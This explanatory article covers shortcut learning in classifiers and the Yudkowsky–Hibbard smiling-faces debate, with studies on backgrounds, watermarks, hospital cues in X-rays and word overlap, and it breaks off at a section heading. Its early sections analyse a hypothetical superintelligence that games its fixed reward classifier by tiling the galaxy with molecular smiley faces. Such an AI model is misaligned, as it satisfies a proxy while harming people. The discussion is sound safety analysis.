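# Shortcut learning in neural networks and the smiling-faces argument

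## What is the smiling-faces argument, and what is a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve a task using a feature that its makers never meant it to use. A program built to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most photographs of cows have grass in them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped many such failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Most of the research concerns neural networks, programs with many adjustable values that a training procedure sets using examples.

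The older smiling-faces argument is about the same kind of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed it between 2006 and 2008 in a book chapter, a blog post and an exchange of emails with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It concerns a machine that learns what a smile is from labelled pictures and then has smiles as its goal. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine could sort every training picture correctly and still have a concept of "smile" that includes things nobody wanted, such as a microscopic smiley face built out of molecules.

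A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category. People usually train it by *supervised learning*. They collect examples labelled with the right category, called a *training set*, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. The *intended concept* is the category that the people who labelled the examples had in mind. Training measures how well the outputs agree with the labels, but it doesn't directly measure how well they agree with the intended concept.

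### A machine that values happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and asked how to make them safe for people. He rejected fixed rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement. He also disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A learning machine needs values to reinforce its behaviour anyway, so he proposed choosing those values well.

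In Hibbard's design, "relatively simple machines" would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness, and to value measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing these values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died. This warning concerns how to add up happiness, and in the column he does not discuss whether the recogniser might have learned something other than happiness.

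Yudkowsky (2008) raises this second worry in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had circulated a draft by early June 2006, and a revised draft is dated 31 August 2006. He presents Hibbard's paragraph as an example of technical failure, meaning code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does. He asks whether a network that has learned to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it would, and if a superintelligence had this network as its source of value, he asks whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

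The argument depends on the classifier staying the same while its surroundings change. When the machine is weak, it can bring about smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its makers hoped and passes every test. Once it can manufacture things at the molecular scale, it can produce objects that satisfy the classifier without pleasing anyone.

### The tank detector

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, a blog post from August 2008, uses a story that had already circulated for years to show that a classifier can pass its tests and still have the wrong concept. In this version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each group until it labels all of them correctly, and it then labels the other half correctly too. In the Pentagon's own tests, however,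 the network does no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the empty forest photographs on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

Because the network also succeeded on the held-back photographs, it must have learned something general rather than memorised a hundred separate pictures. What it learned applied to both halves of the collection because the same people had taken both halves on the same days.

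Yudkowsky called the story a parable "which might or might not be fact", and wrote in a footnote to the chapter that he could find no first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, later searched for one and concluded that the event probably never happened. No chain of citations leads to a report by anyone who was there, and the versions he collected, which go back to 1992, differ on almost everything, including whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether they stood in forest or desert, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed.

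The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky by email in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen connects this with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published a method for finding tanks in aerial photographs. If he is right, Fredkin's suspicion was probably unfounded, because Kanal remembered the method working well enough for the Army to classify the reports, and an earlier study from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. Branwen thinks that biased datasets are a real problem but that the story exaggerates it, and that people would do better to cite real cases.

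The tank detector story therefore provides no evidence. This doesn't affect the logical part of the argument, but it weakens the suggestion that real learners tend to go wrong in this way. That suggestion needs cases, and the tank detector was the only one described in either the post or the chapter's discussion of Hibbard.

### Two datasets

The logical part is clearest in a small example from *Magical Categories*. The training set has three positive examples, all smiles, and eight negative ones: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new items. They include another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, two nanofactories (factories that work at the molecular scale) and two molecular smiley faces. Here are two ways to sort all the items.

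| Items | Classification the makers want | Rival classification |
|---|---|---|
| Training: three smiles | positive | positive |
| Training: frowns, cats, boat, car | negative | negative |
| New: one smile | positive | positive |
| New: frowns, cats, galaxies, nanofactories | negative | negative |
| New: two molecular smiley faces | negative | positive |

The two columns agree on every labelled item, so the training set doesn't favour either classification. Yudkowsky concluded that the classification the machine adopts depends on how it performs induction and that the correct one depends on what its makers want, so neither is a property of the pictures. There are also many more than two candidates. If the rule is unrestricted, the eleven new items can be labelled in 2^11, or 2,048, ways, all consistent with the training set.

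An earlier version of the example, in Yudkowsky's email to Hibbard of 12 June 2006, is weaker. Its negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car, with no frowns, so the rule "any human face" fits the examples as well as "smile" does. The 2008 version rules out "any human face" by including frowns among the negatives. Adding a molecular smiley face to the negatives would rule out the rival in the table in the same way. Hibbard made roughly this point when he remarked that even simple networks can learn the difference between tiny smiley faces and human ones.

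So they can, if somebody supplies the label. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky had already explained why he thought nobody would. He argued that early on, the machine cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, so the case does not arise and nobody corrects the machine. By the time the case does arise, the machine is too powerful to correct. Its makers could try to anticipate such cases, and they could now anticipate this one, but the argument only requires that they miss one.

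### How many concepts are there?

*Magical Categories* also gives the number of possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, and each pixel is either black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that labels every possible image yes or no, so each concept is a choice of which images to include. There are therefore 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

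Yudkowsky's February 2008 post *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* illustrates the reasoning with a smaller example. Suppose a learner has to work out which days are good for tennis. A day has one of three skies and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts of a good one. If the learner can only use rules that either fix an attribute or ignore it, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", only 109 concepts remain, counting the one that rejects every day. If each labelled day eliminates about half of the surviving rules, the learner needs only a handful of examples to find the right one, provided it is among the 109. This learner can never acquire "sunny or warm", because that concept is not among them.

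A learner with no restriction on the concepts it can consider learns nothing about an image until someone labels that image. For every concept that fits the training set and includes a given unseen image, there is another that excludes that image but agrees with the first on all others. The concepts that fit the training set therefore split exactly in half over each unseen image, however many examples the learner has been given.

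This proves that examples alone never determine a concept. When two rules both fit the examples, something else has to make the learner prefer one of them, and this is called *inductive bias*. Yudkowsky described learning as "nearly all inductive bias". In a neural network, the bias comes from the network's architecture and training procedure, among other things.

The count of 2^(2^65536) concepts does not prove that a learner will choose the wrong concept of a smile. It would give the odds only if all concepts were equally likely, and a learner for which they were equally likely would be guessing on every new photograph. Any classifier that works on new photographs must therefore favor some concepts over others. Nearly all of the concepts in the count are arbitrary lists of images with no shorter description, and he said that in practice "we only even think about highly regular concepts".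 The count also applies to children, who learn what a smile is from a modest number of examples. The open question, which counting concepts cannot answer, is how often the intended rule is the first that fits among the fairly simple rules a real learner would arrive at.

### Telling apart and classifying

Hibbard thought the whole scenario absurd. In his first email, on 5 June 2006, he complained that he had never proposed using the primitive Army network to which Yudkowsky had tied his idea. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than a person, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to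 distinguish a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky answered in the 12 June email that telling two things apart is easy. Two photographs are different strings of ones and zeros, so a program can establish that they differ by comparing the strings. He readily agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley from a smiling human, but he denied that any sufficiently intelligent mind would therefore put them in the classes that people prefer, because the pictures don't contain that preference. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had given the network the same photographs with the same labels, a network that learned to detect tanks would have been the stupid one.

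Hibbard replied on 15 June, accepting the change of wording from "recognise" to "classify" but defending the substance of his argument. He argued that people constantly rely on agreement about classifications to know what others mean. In his view, a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforces its learning, and nearly everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face is not a human being.

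Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the 2001 design. Hibbard himself says that the recogniser comes from relatively simple machines and that engineers then fix it in place inside a more intelligent one. The recogniser does not improve as the later machine becomes more intelligent, because that machine did not learn it and is only judged by it. The machine may understand that people would not call the smiley a smile, but that understanding does not change the fixed recogniser, which still issues the reward.

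But Hibbard no longer defended that design. In 2004 he had replaced it with one in which machines keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the agreement of the people recognised so far reinforces that learning. He told Yudkowsky that he rejected hard-wired values and would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the designs. The machine now needs a concept of human agreement, and many molecular loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy it. The reply from consensus does not fully answer this objection, because it only covers what a machine will learn if human agreement reinforces it. The difficulty is building a reinforcement signal that responds only to agreement and not to things that resemble it.

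A later commenter attributes one of the comments under *Magical Categories* to Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. According to the comment, intelligence requires reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, but it might still turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal. Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagree partly because one is talking mainly about the machine's goals and the other about what it can distinguish.

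### Five claims in one argument

The smiling-faces argument contains at least five claims, and people who cite it often mean different ones. Evidence that supports one claim may be irrelevant to another.

The *underdetermination claim* is that labelled examples fit many concepts and so do not determine which one was meant. It rests on the two datasets, where Yudkowsky notes that "both of these classifications are compatible with the training data". The claim is mathematical, so no experiment on classifiers could overturn it.

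The *mismatch claim* is that a learner will often pick a concept other than the intended one. *Magical Categories* says that the machine's inductive bias "may not match what the user has in mind", which hardly anyone would dispute. The email of 6 June 2006 goes much further, calling the problem a "major curse of the entire current field". How often the mismatch occurs and how bad it is are factual questions about particular learners. The documented cases of shortcuts bear mainly on the mismatch claim.

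The *size claim* is that applying more computing power to the same examples does not stop a network from going wrong. Yudkowsky makes it explicitly in the 12 June email, where he writes that even a planet-sized network, "given the same examples", would have gone wrong just as the tank detector did, and adds, "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." Six days earlier, he had used a galaxy-sized network as his example. The claim does not cover a larger network trained on more varied examples. Developers usually enlarge both together, so a test of the size claim has to enlarge the network while keeping the examples the same.

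The *novel-cases claim* is that induction from the training data cannot settle cases the labellers never considered, because those cases leave no trace in the data. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Suppose a machine is shown pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that divide people over a case like Schiavo's played no part in labelling the pictures and "cast no shadow on the training data". This example goes further than the molecular smiley, which everyone rejects at once, because people who had all the facts still disagreed about Schiavo.

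The last claim, the *proxy claim*, is that a smile is only a sign of happiness, even if the machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A machine with enough power, Yudkowsky wrote, would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". Improving the classifier wouldn't help, since in this case it is already perfect. Hibbard had also listed voices, body language and predicted happiness, so the example leaves out part of his proposal. But those are outward signs too, and a powerful machine could produce each of them by some means that has nothing to do with happiness.

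Yudkowsky said that the gap between training and use is "not an unsolvable problem but it is an unpatchable problem". He meant that it could not be fixed case by case and needed a different approach.

### What counts as a shortcut

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject because classifiers with excellent test scores kept failing in use. Geirhos and colleagues list the tank legend among the earlier names for the problem they describe. They give the loose idea of a "wrong concept" a testable definition, starting from a toy problem.

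A small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The trained network does very well on new pictures made in the same way, but it drops to random guessing when the shapes are in other positions. It has learned to classify the pictures by the object's position and ignores its shape.

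The link between position and label here is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. The data had a second spurious correlation. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would also have worked. Several rules therefore fit the same training data, and Geirhos and colleagues sort them into nested sets by the tests they pass.

The widest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. A smaller set within it contains the rules that give the right answers on the training set. Some of these only memorise the training examples and fail on fresh ones, which is known as overfitting. A still smaller set also passes the ordinary test for a classifier, which uses fresh examples from the same source. Researchers shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest, so any accidental pattern created by how the data were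 collected appears in both parts. The smallest set contains the rules that also pass an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. A *shortcut* is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails the out-of-distribution test because it does not use the intended feature.

| Rule for "star" | Training set | Similar test set | Out-of-distribution test |
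|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel is present | fails | fails | fails |
| Picture matches a memorised star | passes | fails | fails |
| Object is at top right or bottom left | passes | passes | fails when position changes |
| Many white pixels | passes | passes | fails when size changes |
| Object has the shape of a star | passes | passes | passes |

The tank detector in the story, if it had existed, would have belonged with the third and fourth rules, because it passed on the photographs the researchers had held back and failed on the Pentagon's. Branwen points out that some people mistakenly say the network failed on the held-back photographs, which makes it a story about memorising and loses the intended lesson.

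Geirhos and colleagues agree with the underdetermination claim almost word for word. They write that a network cannot infer the difference between the shortcut and the intended solution from the training data. They add that the star-and-moon network generalises its rule about position without difficulty, but in a direction nobody intended, so the failure is not one of generalisation as such.

The definition has limits that matter for the smiling-faces argument. An out-of-distribution test exposes only shortcuts that rely on features its designers thought to vary. Changing the positions of the stars catches the rule about position but may miss the rule about white pixels, so passing never shows that a classifier has fully learned the intended concept. Geirhos and colleagues also require a good test to have a well-defined right answer. The Schiavo case, unlike the molecular smiley, has none,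 so this kind of experiment largely cannot test the novel-cases claim. What counts as the intended solution is also, in their words, "clearly in the eye of the beholder". People expect a classifier to go by shape, for instance, because they do so themselves.

The design of the network in the toy problem also bears on the mismatch claim. The network that went by position was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had a separate link to each unit of the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, would not have taken this shortcut. It applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and this different inductive bias would have made the rule about position unavailable, even with the same pictures and labels.

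## Which unintended cues have classifiers relied on?

The tank detector probably never existed, but researchers have documented many classifiers that relied on something other than the intended feature. The cues include the background of a photograph, a photographer's watermark, a metal marker on an X-ray and the words that two sentences share. These cases are the main evidence for the mismatch claim. They show that mismatches happen and how much they can reduce accuracy, but they reveal little about how common mismatches are, because researchers tend to write up the failures they find.

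A case in which the cue got into the data by accident shows that ordinary data collection can create shortcuts, while a case in which researchers planted the cue shows only that a learner will use a shortcut when there is one.

### Backgrounds

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 of these pictures to test whether a classifier could recognise familiar animals in unfamiliar places. The pictures came from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covered 15 classes, such as coyote and bird. The researchers trained a convolutional network on ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and at nine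 new locations.

The network misclassified 19% of the pictures that contained an animal at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The network may have learned which scenery goes with which animal. To reduce the influence of scenery, Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal and trained again. The error was then 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Scenery therefore seems to be part of the explanation, and lighting, camera type or viewing angle may account for the rest. The data are natural, but the experiment measures a loss of accuracy without identifying the cue behind it. *WildIng* (January 2026) tests a wildlife model on the same pictures and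 on others from the African savanna.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set of images, the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another it came from a class chosen at random. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on a matching background.

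The difference was between 6 and 14 percentage points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the object removed, and these still classified 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 11%. In another test, they searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network report the background's class. This figure reflects a deliberate search, not typical use. With random backgrounds, a standard network, ResNet-50, still got 76% right, compared with 82% on matching ones. The cue was natural, since nobody had arranged for insects to appear on leaves, but the test was artificial. Researchers still use composites of this kind. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, places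 objects on plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds to show how much a network can recognise from the object alone.

The best-known case of a classifier relying on the background is one that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it badly on purpose. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an existing neural network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

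The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. They then saw the same photographs with the regions behind each decision marked, after which only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that people with some training can trust such a classifier, but it is weak evidence about what classifiers learn from ordinary data. Writers nevertheless often list it with accidental cases. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for instance, mentions wolves and huskies in the same sentence as a horse classifier that picked up its cue by accident.

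### Watermarks

That horse classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that scored well on it. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to the faces of the people who questioned it.

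They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's score for a category and divides that score among the pixels. If R_p is the share of pixel p and f(x) is the score for image x, then Σ R_p = f(x). A heatmap of the shares shows which parts of the picture contributed most to the score. For one of the classifiers, a deep neural network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark.

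The heatmap only suggested that the classifier was using the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, a cue that had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset.

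However, that classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically, rather than a neural network. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network, which instead relied partly on padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane photographs the padding usually continued a plain blue sky. Changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's output. The tag did influence other deep networks. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a network trained on the same collection gave weight to the tag in at least one horse picture, and in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network trained to pick out horses responded to tags, bars and fences.

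Many pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class happen to have watermarks in Chinese characters. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), earlier researchers computed heatmaps for many pictures, sorted them into groups, and found that VGG16, a widely used network, relied on these characters to recognise cartons. Some carton pictures also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but networks are unlikely to use it because the usual image preparation crops the edges.

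Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this accidental shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by adding a watermark to ImageNet's test photographs, a test they called ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The added watermark is artificial, but the network became sensitive to it through ordinary training on ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that the problem extends beyond cartons. In *SwordBench* (2026), researchers tested newer models by watermarking pictures with the name of a wrong class. This misled CLIP and SigLIP, which are *vision-language models* (trained on images together with text), but had less effect on DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the effect by adding watermarks in a later stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show how sensitive these models are in normal use.

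### Hospitals and X-ray machines

Medical images are a harder test of the mismatch claim, because hospitals collect them for a serious purpose and experts usually supply the diagnoses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

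They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from both sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did, so recognizing an image's source helps predict its label. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

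A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, because the tokens differ between hospitals. But the network could also identify the source without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Small differences in scanning, processing or image compression may be responsible.

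This made it plausible that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
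|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from did not predict the disease, the network did equally well on images from its training hospitals and from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored at its training hospitals and, generally, the worse it did elsewhere. This is the clearest evidence of cause among the natural cases, because the researchers varied only how predictive the cue was. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there had pneumonia. Two of the five comparisons between hospitals in the main study also showed no significant loss.

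A more extreme case involved networks that reportedly detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Several teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

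Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The networks also responded to real changes in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attributed only a minority of the performance to them. A second dataset was collected more carefully, with both kinds of image from the same region of Spain, but it led to a similar loss in performance.

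Researchers still regard the problem as unsolved. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few of the pandemic's models were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem is not specific to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. It proposes software that checks and standardises X-rays before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) provides some support for this focus on data quality. It found differences in sharpness and contrast that gave away the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals, although those three could still contain other cues.

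### Word overlap and other cues in text

Text classifiers can also rely on unintended cues. The study behind the husky experiment describes an accidental case, a classifier that sorted internet discussion group messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94.0% right on held-back messages but only 57.3% on religious web pages, barely above chance, because it relied on message headers and authors' names. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these cues, a new classifier scored lower on the messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the held-back messages would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

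*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied a subtler cue in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a sentence implies any sentence that reuses its words. That assumption fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

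The rule works well on MNLI, the standard training set, though its writers did not intend to favour it. Among pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. The contradicting pairs give little evidence against it, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, and a program could handle those with a separate rule.

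McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. Word overlap and two narrower versions of the same rule give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four programs trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four were nearly perfect where the rules were right and mostly below 10% where they were wrong. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had been swapped. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but ordinary online workers scored 75% where the rules were right and 77% where they were wrong, which suggests that people weren't using the rules.

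Later models did much better on the same test. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3-base, trained on MNLI, got 98.5% right on the word-overlap part. If the misleading pairs still made up half of that part, it must have answered at least 97% of them correctly. BERT still does poorly with ordinary training and got only 9.5% of the misleading overlap cases right in *UNMASK* (2026). Both models learned the task from the same labelled pairs, so the labels alone did not cause the failure. Each model's design and earlier training on other text also mattered. Progress was uneven, though. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a much smaller model.

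A model that scores well on HANS may still use shortcuts for inference. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI's sentence pairs, which should make many of them impossible to judge. GPT-4o, a large language model, still kept 56% of its above-chance performance. It may have used other cues or remembered the examples from its training, and either would inflate its ordinary MNLI score.

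### Changing the cue, changing the site, tracing the pixels

Training data alone cannot show which features are shortcuts, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also points out. Detecting them therefore requires something from outside that data, such as an edited picture, data from another place or a person's judgement about which features should matter.

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a cue is to change that cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes, as with the tag on the Ferrari. The edit itself can also affect the answer, which is why Xiao and colleagues compared composites with other composites and DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches. A more serious weakness is that somebody has to suspect the cue first, as with the stars and moons. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more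 on another, so a network that no longer responds to one cue may have a worse problem with a cue that hasn't been tested.

Testing at a new site exposes any shortcut that fails there, including ones nobody has thought of, and this is how Zech's team found that something was wrong. But a drop in accuracy has many possible causes. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) saw the AUC of a COVID-19 model fall from 0.76 to 0.67 between two datasets from the same institution. The fall alone doesn't show whether the patients, the disease, the labels or a shortcut had changed. A shortcut that works at both sites causes no drop, so the test misses it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both of their datasets. If men and women had different rates of COVID-19 in both places, a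 network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass.

A heatmap of the pixels that influenced a decision can suggest a cue that nobody suspected, as it did with the horse tag. But it doesn't show what it was about those pixels that mattered. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network used signs of disease or the contrast of a particular scanner. Cues spread across the whole picture, like those that identified the hospitals, may not stand out anywhere on the heatmap. People can also overlook cues that are visible there. Lapuschkin's team looked through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes without noticing the aeroplane padding, and found it only after a program had grouped similar heatmaps together.

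Some newer methods search for cues without heatmaps. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to rank pictures by how well they match a word. A second model describes each picture, and the researchers check which descriptions are unusually common near the top. When one model ranked photographs of faces by how well they matched the word "person", the share of smiling faces among the top pictures was 12 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. In a second collection, the difference was 6 points. For another model, smiling was less common near the top in the first collection and slightly more common in the second, so an association found in one collection does not always hold in another. The method also misses anything the descriptions leave out.

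### How predictive the cues were

In most of these cases the cue was nearly as predictive as the *core feature*, the feature that makes the label correct, and sometimes it was easier to use. Snow identified every wolf in the 20 chosen photographs, and the source of an X-ray identified every COVID-19 case. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than the network achieved within either hospital, where it had to use other features. Word overlap gave the right answer for 89% of the MNLI pairs to which the rule applied. The horse tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse photographs but on hardly any others, so a photograph with the tag was very likely to show a horse.

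Backgrounds predicted the label less reliably, and networks relied on them less. Changing the background lowered accuracy in the ImageNet experiments by between 6 and 22 points, whereas accuracy on HANS fell much further. Weakening the link between cue and label during training also reduced the reliance. The pneumonia networks stopped losing accuracy in Indiana when both hospitals in the training data had the same rate of disease. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, close to chance.

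The underdetermination claim concerns rules that fit every labelled example, but a learner can also end up with an unintended rule that some of its training examples contradict. BERT behaved as if it had learned the word-overlap rule, even though 261 labelled training examples contradicted it.

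## Do image classifiers judge by texture instead of shape?

Snow, watermarks and metal tokens each misled particular classifiers. In 2018 researchers claimed more broadly that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet generally recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. If so, the mismatch claim would hold for a family of widely used networks, even though nobody had planted the cue. The texture claim became the standard account of what such networks learn. Later experiments have overturned part of it, and researchers were still disputing the rest in 2026.

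### The cue-conflict experiment

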